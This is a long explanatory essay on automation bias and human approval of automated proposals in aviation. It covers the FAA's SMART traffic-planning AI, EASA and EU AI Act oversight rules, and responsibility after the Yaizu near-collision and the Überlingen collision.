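Approving a proposal takes less effort than working one out, and people may lose track of a situation when they no longer have to choose what to do. Onnasch and colleagues looked for this effect in a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They ranked the versions of automation within each experiment by how much of the work the computer did, then correlated that ranking with people's performance. A correlation of 1 would mean that performance always rose with more automation, and −1 would mean that it always fell.

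More automation tended to improve routine performance (average correlation 0.51) but worsen performance after the automation failed and people had to do the task themselves (−0.34). The researchers compared this to a tall tree falling farther than a short one. More automation also tended to reduce workload, although the evidence was less consistent.

The trade-off looked sharper when automation went from analysing information to selecting an action. In the six experiments that spanned this change, the correlation with routine performance rose to 0.68 and the correlation with recovery fell to −0.90, but the latter figure is very uncertain because only two of the six measured recovery. In an approval system, the computer has already selected the action, whereas a conflict alert that leaves the controller to devise the solution only analyses information.

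Taking over from a failed computer is also different from catching its mistakes. When the automation failed in these experiments, it stopped helping altogether, which is usually easier to notice than a plausible but wrong proposal. The meta-analysis counted acceptance of bad advice under a broader measure, people's awareness of the situation. The average correlation for that measure was −0.29. Five experiments found a loss of awareness, four found no effect and two found an improvement.

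Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces at all. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and have emergent behaviour that an experimenter cannot deduce from a simplified task. This is a good reason not to apply a correlation from a student experiment to a control room, and it means that a designer should test the actual tool with the people who will use it. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the whole pattern, which also appears in some experiments with pilots and controllers.

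### How well the results apply to trained crews

The most obvious objection to Skitka's experiments is that the participants were students taking part for course credit, with two five-minute practice runs and nothing to lose if they followed a wrong prompt. Airline pilots have years of training, standard procedures and a strong interest in arriving safely, so one would expect them to approve fewer wrong prompts.

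The available comparisons give little support to the idea that experience protects people from following wrong prompts. Virtually all the professional pilots in the engine fire trials acted on the false message, while the students followed 65% of their wrong prompts. This does not show that pilots are worse, because the tasks differed too much, and a fire is more urgent than a gauge in a red zone. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found automation bias in both novices and experts. In the meta-analysis, experienced participants showed much the same trade-off as others, though only three of the 18 experiments used experts.

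Experience may even have opposite effects on the two errors. A pilot who has seen thousands of correct proposals has less reason to check the next one, and so is more likely to approve a wrong one. A pilot who has seen hundreds of nuisance alerts may dismiss a true warning, as some pilots seem to do with resolution advisories. Which error is more common probably depends on the tool's record, so designers can't look up a single error rate for trained crews.

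Wrong proposals are also much rarer in service than in experiments. About one prompt in sixteen was wrong in Skitka's first study, and all of Olson and Sarter's descents contained a conflict. If a cockpit system made one wrong proposal in 10,000, most pilots would seldom or never see one, and their checking could well become less careful than in the laboratory. Researchers cannot easily reproduce long experience with such a reliable system in a short experiment.

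Small samples also limit these experiments. *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (Van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025) compared how quickly 20 airline pilots in a moving-base simulator noticed gradual engine failure or icing when flying by hand and with automation. This is a more realistic test than having a student watch gauges, but it measured how pilots notice problems, not how they approve proposals. If an approval experiment used 20 pilots and all of them caught a wrong proposal, the true rate of wrong approval could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Airlines could get better estimates by planting occasional wrong proposals in the simulator sessions their crews already fly, as long as they also counted how often the same crews rejected correct ones.

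## AI that recommends and a human who decides: the FAA's 2026 tool and European rules

On 21 September 2026 the FAA began using an AI tool called SMART (Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes and Trajectories) in the airspace around Washington. SMART plans traffic to avoid delays and does not warn of collisions. Its human approvers have hours or days to examine a proposal, so they cannot easily blame a poor check on lack of time, although they may still approve wrong proposals for other reasons.

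### What SMART predicts and proposes

SMART looks for places and times where flights will exceed what an airport or a block of airspace can handle, then suggests different routes or departure times. The FAA's 22 June press release, *MODERN SKIES* (2026), announced that the company Air Space Intelligence would build SMART as part of a larger system for the FAA's Command Center, which balances traffic against capacity across the country. Until then, staff often had to piece together information on weather and airport capacity from numerous screens and spreadsheets. According to Belmore's *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool* (2026), SMART combines about 200 streams of data, including controller staffing.

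The FAA's fact sheet *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* says SMART will "identify potential conflicts before they occur". Most of these are scheduling problems, such as 40 flights due to land in an hour at an airport that can accept 30, rather than the kind of conflict that a conflict alert detects. If nobody resolves a scheduling problem like this, the usual result is a delay.

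Officials have given very different figures for how far ahead SMART can predict problems. In April, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy described software that would flag problems up to 45 days ahead and suggest moving individual flights by a few minutes (Quartz, 2026). Daleo, in *FAA's AI-Powered Air Traffic Management System Could Debut in September*, mentions predictions up to six months ahead. At the launch, the FAA spoke of hours or days, according to Ryan's (2026) *FAA Launches AI-Supported Air Traffic Tool*. The longer periods make sense for airline timetables, but nobody can forecast thunderstorms six weeks in advance.

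### Who approves a recommendation

The FAA has not given SMART control of aircraft, and controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. Belmore reports that FAA staff review every recommendation and that local leaders at air traffic facilities can accept or decline its scheduling suggestions. At least on paper, then, the tool's recommendations take effect only with human consent.

It is less clear how much say controllers have. WFTV's *New AI system launched to assist air traffic controllers with flight routes* (2026) reports the FAA's statement that controllers will be responsible for every final choice, which isn't quite the same as review by staff and local leaders. A manager might accept a plan in the morning, and a controller would handle the resulting traffic that afternoon. The controller could still turn or slow an aircraft to keep it clear of another, but would not have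 approved the plan.

Dispatchers at Alaska Airlines use Flyways AI, another product from the same company, to look at several options and try out ideas before they choose a route, according to OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026). They have to think about what makes one route better than another, a step that someone who only accepts or declines a single suggestion can skip. The FAA's reviewers might therefore catch more errors if SMART also showed them the alternatives it had rejected.

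### A long time budget does not guarantee a real check

Pilots have to act on a resolution advisory within seconds. If SMART proposes a change to flights that depart in six hours, a reviewer who spends half an hour on it uses only a twelfth of the time available. In the decision rule from the first section, the protection lost to delay (d) is then close to zero, and approval is worthwhile when

(1 − p)·r·F > p·w·M

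Here p is the share of recommendations that are good. Reviewers reject a share r of the bad recommendations and a share w of the good ones. Accepting a bad recommendation causes a loss F, and refusing a good one causes a loss M.

Even if it adds no delay, a weak check can do more harm than good. The students in Skitka's first experiment rejected about 35% of wrong prompts and failed to act correctly on about 6% of right ones. If the harm from a bad reroute equals the benefit from a good one, reviewers with the same error rates would improve on automatic acceptance only if fewer than about 86% of SMART's recommendations were good. If the harm is ten times the benefit, the threshold rises to about 98%.

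Traffic managers may well do much better than students who had a few seconds per prompt, because they know their airspace and can ask a colleague. However, they can't recalculate a forecast built from 200 streams of data, so they have to take it partly on trust. They can judge whether the plan would cause trouble in an area that SMART has assessed incorrectly, for example by sending extra flights through a short-staffed sector. Such problems resemble the side effects that Olson and Sarter's pilots missed, and hurried reviewers might miss them too. Reviewers would need to see which problem the recommendation is meant to solve and how it would affect nearby traffic.

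A wrong approval should also do far less harm here than in a cockpit. If SMART sends too many aircraft into one sector, controllers can still hold some of them back, and conflict alerts and TCAS remain in place. The main danger is indirect. The fact sheet promises growth while "maximizing existing airspace capacity", and controllers in fuller airspace have less room to adjust when a forecast is wrong. Nobody has yet shown that SMART has this effect, but it is a more realistic concern than the software directing two aircraft into a collision.

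### Objections from Congress

On the day SMART started, Representative Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National Airport, called for the FAA to suspend it. In *Beyer Calls For Suspension Of AI System Deployed By FAA* (2026), he said he had learned that controllers were not consulted on the design or trained before the launch, and that they had been told the system could adjust schedules and potentially routes. He wanted it suspended at least until controllers' feedback and independently verified stress tests showed it was safe.

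Beyer also described SMART as "a system that holds Americans' lives in its hands", which overstates the role of a planning tool whose suggestions people can decline. His complaint about training is stronger, because a reviewer who doesn't know how a tool tends to fail can hardly tell which suggestions to doubt.

In its replies, the government mostly stressed that people remain in charge. In the spring, Duffy had said "hell no" to AI replacing controllers. A few days before the launch, he promised "a slow roll into the airspace" and said the tools differed from the advanced general-purpose models that worry people, according to Ryan's *Duffy* (2026). FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford defended the tool as "transformational" in a Reuters interview quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*. He argued that better tools would lead to better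 decisions.

Some critics objected instead that the $875 million programme would not solve the bigger problems of air traffic control, according to Rose's NPR report, *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026). Beyer similarly objected to using AI as a substitute for rebuilding the controller workforce.

By 2 October, Beyer had spoken to Bedford and said the conversation had eased some of his worries, according to Graham's *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). But a week later, he was one of six members who led a letter asking the FAA to pause SMART (Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez, McClain Delaney, Beyer, Mfume, Subramanyam, and Elfreth Lead Calls to Pause*, 2026).

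The letter, which Representative Ocasio-Cortez (2026) published, warned of automation bias among overworked staff and asked some unusually practical questions about approval:

- How much weight should controllers and traffic management specialists give a recommendation?
- Can they override it after local leaders have accepted it, and how does the FAA document that?
- Does the FAA record which recommendations people accept and which they override?
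- Which measurements will decide whether the trial has succeeded?

The members also asked whether the FAA had completed its usual safety risk assessment and how SMART performed in severe weather, with degraded data or during an outage. They also asked whether the Department of Transportation had classified SMART as "high-impact" under a White House memorandum. The memorandum puts AI in traffic control systems in that category, which requires testing before use, an independently reviewed impact assessment and operator training. The classification may depend on whether a tool that plans traffic counts as part of a system that controls it.

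### Expansion and first results

The letter described a 90-day evaluation in the Washington area, which would have lasted until 20 December, before a wider rollout. Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, reported on 11 November, 51 days into that period, that the FAA was extending SMART to the airspace of all 22 American en route centres. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, noted that the expansion came despite earlier concerns in Congress about testing and oversight. The FAA had said at the launch that it would expand SMART gradually over several months, so the expansion was faster than either the letter or that statement had suggested.

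In those first weeks SMART helped reroute 180 flights, saving each an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, according to Slashdot's *FAA Expands AI Advice to Manage Air Traffic Congestion* (2026), which draws on a report in Ars Technica. That comes to about 30 hours of flying and 14,000 gallons.

The savings are welcome but small. They affected three to four flights a day, while Reagan National handles about 24 million passengers a year, or some 650 flights a day if each carries 100 people. A limited trial could hardly have produced much more. The figures also omit how many recommendations the reviewers refused and how those flights would have fared if the recommendations had been accepted, which one would need to know to judge the human check. If staff accepted every recommendation, SMART may have been excellent or the review may have been a formality, and an average saving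 of 10 minutes is compatible with both.

### EASA's levels of authority

European regulators have tried to define in advance how much authority a person keeps. In a 2024 concept paper, *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, EASA divided AI systems into three levels, each with two parts. The examples in the last column are not EASA's. Most don't use machine learning, so they match the levels only in how authority is divided.

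| Level | What the system does | Authority left to the person | Closest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | The camera system that would alert pilots to "No Entry" signs |
| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | SMART |
| 2A | Carries out what the person directs | Full | A flight management computer that follows a change once the pilot confirms it |
| 2B | Decides and acts under supervision | Partial | Airbus's automatic response to RAs |
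| 3A | Decides and acts, with the person stepping in when alerted | Limited | Auto GCAS |
| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | Autoland with an unconscious pilot and nobody else aboard who can fly |

Some of these placements are debatable. SMART would belong at 2A if the software sent out the new route by itself once a person accepted its suggestion. EASA expects people and machines at 2B to share goals and adjust how they divide the work, but the Airbus autopilot mode does not do this. Autoland's level on the same flight would depend on whether the pilots were awake, and the King Air's pilots in Colorado could have taken over at any time.

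A more serious limitation is that the scale doesn't show whether approval works. It describes the authority that a designer assigns to a person, and that authority is "full" for everything from 1A to 2A. A traffic manager who examines each suggestion has the same authority as one who accepts them all without reading them. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to test how often each catches bad suggestions.

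### EASA's proposed rules and the EU AI Act

EASA began to turn this guidance into rules in November 2025 with a proposal on AI trustworthiness, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07. The consultation closed in February 2026. The proposal contains general specifications and guidance on assuring the quality of AI systems, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal to apply them to particular fields of aviation, so the first does not by itself define what an air traffic control provider must do.

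In its concept paper, EASA says that, for human oversight, the system should explain its output in a form that suits the user's task and the time available, indicate how reliable the output is, and monitor whether it is operating in the conditions it was designed for. A warning that appears only when the data are unusual gives the reviewer a reason to look harder at that suggestion, unlike the constant "Verify" label in Skitka's experiment. It would help less with an error that the system makes with high confidence in ordinary conditions.

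Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the union's general law on artificial intelligence, contains a similar requirement. People who oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias, which it mentions by name. Skitka's training experiment suggests that such awareness helps, but only partly.

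Article 14 applies to aviation only indirectly. The act exempts products covered by the EU's main aviation safety regulation from most of its provisions. Article 108 instead requires the European Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, into account when it makes aviation rules about AI used as a safety component. EASA wrote its proposal partly for this purpose. The act's separate list of high-risk uses includes safety components for managing road traffic but doesn't mention air traffic.

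European rules could therefore leave it unclear which safeguards apply to a European version of SMART. Its maker could argue that software for reducing delays is not a safety component, much as the FAA describes SMART as a planning layer. A regulator could answer that a bad plan may overload controllers. This dispute would closely resemble the American question of whether SMART is "high-impact".

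### Approval by risk in computer security

Computer security teams face a similar choice with far more alerts, and some of their software requires approval only for the riskier actions. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint, which looks for malicious software on an organisation's computers, lets administrators choose how much it does without approval. The fully automatic setting removes or isolates files classified as malicious. One intermediate setting does the same for most files but requires an administrator's approval for those in core system folders.

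The intermediate setting follows the decision rule because it requires approval where F is largest. Quarantining a harmless document is a reversible nuisance, but removing part of the operating system can disable the computer. In April 2010, a faulty update caused McAfee's antivirus software to treat a vital Windows file as a virus, and computers in many organisations stopped working properly.

Microsoft reported in 2021 that customers on the fully automatic setting had 40% more high-confidence malware removed than customers on lower settings. This fits the idea that alerts awaiting approval often go unanswered. But this was a vendor's uncontrolled comparison of its own customers, who chose their own settings, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. It also counts successful removals without showing how many harmless files the software removed.

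The arrangement would suit some aviation tools better than others. SMART could apply a two-minute change of departure time automatically but require approval for a plan that moves dozens of flights into another centre's airspace. Reviewers would then have fewer suggestions to check and more time for each. Sorting cockpit alerts by the system's confidence would be riskier, because false satellite positions can cause a terrain warning system to report, with full confidence, a mountain that isn't there. A pilot also can't undo a steep climb through another aircraft's altitude the way a security team can restore a file the next day.

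### Is a nominal approver worth having?

Duffy's promise that AI will not manage the airspace reflects a widely held position in aviation. The pilots' federation, IFALPA, accepted automatic collision avoidance only if pilots could disconnect it, and many objections to SMART came from people who wanted controllers to have more say. Their best argument is that people have information the software lacks, as when a controller dismisses a conflict alert because of an agreement with a pilot. A person who makes the decision can also be held accountable for the outcome.

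By contrast, Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that called for human oversight and concluded in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that people are mostly unable to provide it. The requirement can also make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because officials can point to the person who is supposed to correct it. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, agencies should have to show that it is suitable and that the planned oversight works.

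The 737 MAX gives some support to his second point, since Boeing's confidence in pilots' reactions helped justify a weaker design. An approver who catches a third of errors is useful if the designers build the system as though nobody will catch any, but can make things worse if they assume the approver will catch every error and so work less on preventing them.

Keeping the human decision in SMART seems right because the delay does so little harm and reviewers may know about local problems that aren't in the data. But the FAA hasn't yet published evidence that the review works. It could collect some fairly easily by logging every refusal with a reason, then comparing how the flights in refused plans went with what SMART had predicted. It could also plant a few bad plans in training sessions, as airlines could in their simulators. If reviewers accept nearly all of the bad plans, the FAA should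 redesign the review or stop counting it as a safeguard.

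## Who is held responsible: the Yaizu near-collision and the Überlingen collision

People who pass on or approve an instruction that turns out to be wrong may have to answer for it in court. Near Yaizu in 2001 and Überlingen in 2002, a controller told a crew to descend just before their TCAS instructed them to climb. Both crews followed the controller, while in each case the other aircraft also descended, as its own TCAS had instructed. The near-collision at Yaizu injured about 100 people, and the collision at Überlingen killed 71.

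### The wrong flight number at Yaizu

On 31 January 2001, two Japan Airlines aircraft were converging near Yaizu, Japan. They were carrying 677 people, according to SKYbrary. Flight 907, a Boeing 747, was climbing to 39,000 feet, and Flight 958, a DC-10, was level at 37,000. A trainee controller was handling both while a colleague supervised. The times below come from the Supreme Court of Japan's 2010 decision.

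| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 15:54:15 | Flight 907 turns left along its planned route, and a conflict alert appears on the controllers' screen |
| 15:54:27 | The trainee means to send Flight 958 down to 35,000 feet but says "907" |
| About 15:54:32 | Flight 907's first officer reads the instruction back with the flight number, and neither controller notices the mistake; the captain starts to descend |
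| 15:54:34 | Flight 958 receives an RA to descend, and its captain follows it |
| 15:54:35 | Flight 907 receives an RA to climb, but its captain keeps descending |
| 15:55:06 | Flight 907's captain dives steeply to avoid a collision, which throws people around the cabin |
| 15:55:11 | Flight 907 passes about 10 metres below Flight 958 |

Tokyo Weekender's *On this Day in Japan* (2021) puts the number of injured at 100. The criminal case concerned 57 of them.

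The captain had several reasons for descending against the RA. He could see the DC-10 and thought he could avoid it by eye. He assumed the controller wanted him to pass below it, and he did not know whether it had a working TCAS. He had also reduced the engines to idle, and feared that a climb in thin air might stall the aircraft. It would not have stalled, but nobody had given crews the performance data showing this.

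No rule settled which instruction pilots should follow. A government circular said only that pilots who left their assigned altitude because of an RA would not be breaking the law. The airline's manual told captains to follow an RA immediately unless they judged it dangerous. Japan's accident investigators concluded that ICAO's provisions were not clear enough. They published their report on 12 July 2002, eleven days after the collision at Überlingen.

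### The case against the controllers

Police accused the captain and the two controllers, but only the controllers stood trial. The Tokyo District Court acquitted them in 2006. The presiding judge found that they could not have foreseen the accident and that the wrong flight number had not caused it, according to The Japan Times' *Controllers acquitted in 01 near miss* (2006). The Tokyo High Court overturned the acquittals in April 2008, and the Supreme Court upheld the convictions four to one in October 2010. The trainee received a suspended 12-month sentence and the supervisor a suspended 18-month sentence, and both lost their jobs. The Japan Times' *Air traffic controllers guilty verdicts final* (2010) calls them the first controllers to be held criminally responsible for a near-collision.

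The Supreme Court's majority reasoned that the captain's decision did not break the causal link between the slip and the injuries, because the trainee's instruction had strongly influenced him and no rule required him to disregard it. They also thought the danger was foreseeable, because the controllers knew roughly how TCAS worked and should have expected Flight 958 to receive an RA to descend. If Flight 907 obeyed the trainee, both aircraft would then descend. In the majority's view, the unclear rules and missing performance data meant only that the controllers did not deserve all of the blame.

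Justice Ryuko Sakurai dissented on both points. The controllers had no display of RAs and learned of these RAs only after the near-collision. Even if they could have guessed that TCAS would intervene, they had no reason to expect a captain to go against its instructions, since TCAS works by sending the two aircraft in opposite directions. Sakurai also thought that the captain had made his own decision, and that he decided wrongly because the authorities and the airline had not told him what he needed to know.

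JFAS, a safety council of Japanese aviation unions, had criticized the High Court's similar reasoning in *ニアミス事故控訴審判決に対する見解と今後の活動* (2008). The court had held that pilots could not predict RAs but controllers could, because controllers knew the flight plans and the surrounding traffic.

Sakurai and the unions are more convincing than the majority about foreseeability. The first RA came about two seconds after the trainee stopped speaking, and the majority expected a controller to predict, during an emergency, an instruction that never appears on the controller's screen. The defence was less convincing when it argued that the slip itself was harmless because the aircraft would have crossed about 1,000 feet apart if Flight 958 had stayed level. The rules at that altitude required 2,000 feet or five nautical miles.

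The supervisor's conviction is the most relevant to systems that act unless vetoed. She gave no instruction herself, but the court convicted her because she assumed the trainee had named the right flight and did not correct him. Her sentence was longer than his. The readback gave her a second chance to hear the number, but she had only a few seconds to catch a single wrong word.

### The last minute over Überlingen

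Seventeen months later, on the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots were both flying at 36,000 feet over southern Germany. Skyguide, the Swiss air traffic control company, was handling them from Zurich. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), from Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU), gives this timeline.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
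|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Both crews receive a traffic advisory |
| 21:34:49 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly to 35,000 feet because of crossing traffic |
| 21:34:56 | As he finishes, the Tupolev's crew begin to descend and receive an RA to climb; the Boeing's crew receive an RA to descend |
| 21:34:58 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
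| 21:34:59 | The Tupolev's copilot points out the RA to climb; the instructor, who is in command, replies that the controller is guiding them down |
| 21:35:00 | An audible conflict alert sounds in Zurich, but nobody notices it |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats the instruction, then says the other aircraft is ahead to the right, although it is to the left |
| 21:35:10 | The Boeing's crew receive an RA to descend faster |
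| 21:35:19 | The Boeing's crew report a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear them |
| 21:35:24 | The Tupolev's crew receive an RA to climb faster, and the copilot points it out |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

Once the controller saw the Tupolev descending, he thought he had solved the problem. He turned to another workstation, where a delayed Airbus was calling on a different frequency. His radar picture updated only every 12 seconds, so it did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision.

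The Tupolev's crew would have been safer staying level than obeying the controller. By a rough calculation, the Boeing, following its first resolution advisory (RA), would then have passed about 700 feet below them. Swiss officials cited a simulation in which the first RAs kept the aircraft safely apart when both crews followed them.

### An alert the controller did not know was missing

Technicians were working on the Zurich centre's systems that night. From 21:13 the controller's radar ran in a fallback mode that had no visual conflict alert. He did not know the alert was missing, and nothing on the display showed it.

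The visual alert was designed to appear 120 seconds before two aircraft came within 6.5 nautical miles of each other at similar altitudes. Judging by the distances that the BFU recovered from the Tupolev's TCAS, it should have appeared at about 21:33:00. The BFU calculated that the controller had until 21:33:49 to tell the Tupolev to descend and still keep the required separation, so the alert would have given him almost 50 seconds. Without it, he began his first instruction a minute after that deadline. The audible alert still worked, but it came too late to help him find the conflict.

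Controllers in Karlsruhe, Germany, did have a working alert, which warned them at 21:33:24. They tried eleven times to phone Zurich, but the direct lines were off for the maintenance work. They did not warn the crews by radio, because the rules required them to coordinate with the Zurich controller first.

The Zurich controller was also working alone. A second controller had gone to rest at about 21:15, as night staff had done for years with management's knowledge. The remaining controller had to cover two workstations and some of the supervisor's duties. He did not know that a manager and a system specialist were there to help.

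### What each crew had learned about priority

The Boeing's operator told its crews to follow an RA immediately and never to manoeuvre against it. Crews could disregard an RA only if they had positively identified the other aircraft and were sure that no change of path was needed. Both pilots had practised RAs in a simulator.

The Tupolev's manual contradicted itself. One passage prohibited any manoeuvre against an RA. Another said that the most important way to avoid a collision was to keep watch and obey air traffic control, and described TCAS as an additional instrument. A table listed the response to an RA as a recommendation. The crew had studied TCAS in class and in a parked aircraft but had not practised RAs in a simulator, and according to the airline they had never received one in flight.

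International rules did little to resolve the contradiction. One ICAO document warned against opposite manoeuvres, but it was a technical annex. ICAO's operating procedures said that nothing in them should prevent pilots from using their "best judgement and full authority". European guidance was the clearest, telling pilots to follow the RA if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but it did not apply to either airline.

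The BFU listed two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late, and the Tupolev's crew continued to descend against the RA. The BFU also listed systemic causes: incomplete and partly contradictory rules on TCAS, management's failure to keep the workstations staffed, and its tolerance of controllers working alone at night.

Several countries disputed this account in statements attached to BFU's *Reconstruction of flightpath of B757-200 and TU154M according to radardata*. Bahrain, where the Boeing's operator was based, complained that the findings could make individuals look at fault when "the environment in which they were placed conspired against them". Russia argued that the Boeing's crew had heard the controller send the Tupolev down and could have avoided the collision. That is a lot to expect of the crew, who would have had to disobey an RA based on a radio call to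 another aircraft.

### The RA takes priority

In October 2002 the BFU asked ICAO to require pilots to follow RAs whatever a controller said. ICAO changed its procedures in November 2003 and now tells pilots to follow an RA even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction to manoeuvre. The reason is mainly practical, since TCAS has fresher information than a controller, whose picture may be 12 seconds old.

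Engineers also changed TCAS. The version aboard both aircraft at Überlingen could reverse an RA only after the aircraft had swapped vertical positions by more than 100 feet. The two aircraft descended together, less than 100 feet apart, so TCAS did not reverse either RA. Version 7.1, released in 2010, can reverse an RA in this situation.

*Appreciating Value* (Rosenkrans, 2011) quotes an FAA circular stating that a crew who do not respond to an RA in effect take responsibility for safe separation. The circular's 2001 edition said much the same, before either event had changed the international rules.

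This rule is sensible for a crew who see an RA and decide not to follow it, but it fits badly when the crew are overloaded or have not noticed the RA, because they have made no decision. The same circular lists fear of later FAA scrutiny among the reasons crews hesitate to leave their cleared altitude. Crews therefore need to know that regulators will not punish them for following an RA, but the circular's sentence covers only crews who do not follow one.

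It is also unclear who is to blame when a crew follow an RA that is wrong. The controller is then no longer responsible for separating their aircraft, and the crew are doing what the rules require.

### Managers, the German state and the manufacturers

Swiss prosecutors charged eight Skyguide employees over the Überlingen collision. In September 2007 a court in Bülach, near Zurich, convicted four of them of negligent manslaughter. Three managers received suspended one-year sentences, and the maintenance project leader was fined 13,500 Swiss francs, according to DW's *Air Traffic Execs Guilty* (2007). Swissinfo reported that the court said having two controllers on duty could have prevented the collision.

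The court acquitted the controller who had been resting. According to SKYbrary's legal summary, *B752/T154, Skyguide, Uberlingen Germany, 2002*, one ground for the acquittals was that working alone in light traffic had been common practice. The managers had blamed the controllers' unprofessional conduct, but the judge said nobody could escape responsibility by pointing to someone else who might have prevented the disaster, according to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*.

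The controller on duty during the Überlingen collision never stood trial. A man who had lost his wife and two children in the collision killed him in 2004.

A civil court in Konstanz ruled in July 2006 that Germany was also liable for the Überlingen collision because it had never validly transferred the task of securing its airspace to Switzerland, according to DW's *Germany Found Responsible for 2002 Mid-Air Collision* (2006). Relatives also sued Honeywell and ACSS, the manufacturers of the TCAS equipment. Spanish courts held both companies liable, even though the Tupolev's crew had disobeyed a correct RA.

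### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish named the pattern that Bahrain complained about. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argues that blame for a failure in a partly automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the system and the organisations behind it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and Air France flight 447.

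Yaizu fits this pattern in part. The trainee had full control over which flight number to say, so some of the blame was fair. But the court found the injuries foreseeable by relying on RAs that the controllers could neither control nor see. It acknowledged that unclear rules and missing information had contributed, yet the people responsible for them faced no charges.

At Überlingen the managers tried to pass the blame to the operators, and the court rejected this. The case is good evidence that blame does not inevitably fall on operators. It is weaker evidence that courts generally resist shifting blame to them, because the operator who made the immediate mistake had died, and prosecutors might have charged him too had he lived.

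Responsibility was also easier to assign in the Überlingen case, because Skyguide's managers had tolerated a specific practice for years and a second controller would have been an obvious remedy. The missing priority rule at Yaizu was an omission shared by ICAO, the Japanese authorities and the airline, which made it much harder to charge anyone in particular.

The FAA's SMART tool could create a similar problem. If an overloaded sector led to a collision, the controller would be the easiest person to blame, even for a plan that a manager had accepted hours earlier.

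### The case for a named approver

Making a particular person answerable for a decision has benefits. That person can explain the decision, learn from it and warn colleagues. Victims know whom to question, and an approver who expects to give reasons may check more carefully.

Both events support the point about explanation. Flight 907's captain feared a stall and doubted that the DC-10 had TCAS. No flight recorder could have shown this, and his reasons exposed gaps in what pilots had been told. The Zurich controller spoke to investigators four times and, according to the BFU, answered all their questions fully. He could tell them that he did not know his visual alert was missing.

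Neither event shows that a criminal trial is needed to explain what went wrong. ICAO changed its rules four years before the Swiss convictions and almost seven before the Japanese case ended. FlightGlobal reported that the international controllers' federation, IFATCA, opposed prosecutors using information from safety investigations as evidence, because this would make witnesses less cooperative. It isn't clear whether the Japanese courts used such information as evidence. The legal scholar Suzuki, in *日本航空機ニアミス事故と刑事司法*, could not establish how they had treated the investigators' report.

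Justice Koji Miyakawa, one of the majority, rejected immunity for controllers. He doubted the public would accept that exempting people in such a case made aviation safer. His objection is fair against a blanket exemption, since the injured had a reasonable claim to a public account of what went wrong. But compensation does not require convicting an operator. The civil rulings over Überlingen made a state and two companies liable, all of which could pay far more than any controller.

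The more recent Washington collision shows the same separation between legal liability and safety findings. In December 2025 the US government admitted in a lawsuit that negligence by the controller and the army helicopter's crew had helped to cause the collision. As their employer, the government was therefore liable to compensate the victims' families. The NTSB's findings, however, concentrated on the helicopter route and the wider system.

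### Dividing responsibility when a system acts alone

If a system acts without approval, investigators need records of what it detected, what it did and whether anyone tried to stop it. At Überlingen they recovered data on both aircraft from the Tupolev's damaged TCAS computer, but the Zurich centre's system did not log whether the audible alert was on. The BFU asked for equipment that could replay exactly what a controller's screen had shown and record sounds around the workstation.

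A log of approvals can create a crumple zone. An entry showing that a controller accepted a plan looks like proof that the controller was responsible, even if the screen did not show the plan's main risk. The log should therefore record what the screen showed, any missing alerts and how long the controller had to decide.

Staff reports can reveal problems before an accident, but people who expect punishment may not report them. Many aviation organisations therefore support a "just culture". ATC Network's *Front line operators and Flight Safety Foundation criticize the conviction* defines this as not punishing front-line staff for actions in keeping with their experience and training, except for gross negligence or wilful violations. A slip of the tongue like the trainee's at Yaizu would normally be protected. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report confidentially to a NASA-run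 system, and the FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that pilots report promptly. This protection does not cover accidents or crimes.

Protected reporting works only if somebody acts on the reports. In May 2001, the same Zurich controller had let two aircraft get too close while working alone. The company discussed the incident for 30 minutes, kept no record of the discussion, and added a distance scale to controllers' screens, but it did not change the night staffing. On the night of the collision, the fallback mode had also removed the distance scale.

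Victims can pursue the manufacturer for harm caused by the system itself. A new EU directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly includes software. Victims do not have to prove that the manufacturer was negligent, and a court can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it too hard to prove. If a defect and a third party's mistake both contributed, such as a controller's error, the manufacturer is still fully liable to the victim, such as an injured passenger. In 2025, the European Commission abandoned a separate proposal on AI liability that would have made negligence claims easier to bring.

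Compensation may still leave people feeling that nobody has been held responsible for a disaster. Boeing accepted civil liability for the Ethiopian 737 MAX crash, in which MCAS acted on false data. In November 2025 an American judge dismissed the criminal case against Boeing after the company reached a $1.1 billion agreement with prosecutors, over objections from victims' families. A jury had already acquitted the only individual charged, a former Boeing technical pilot.

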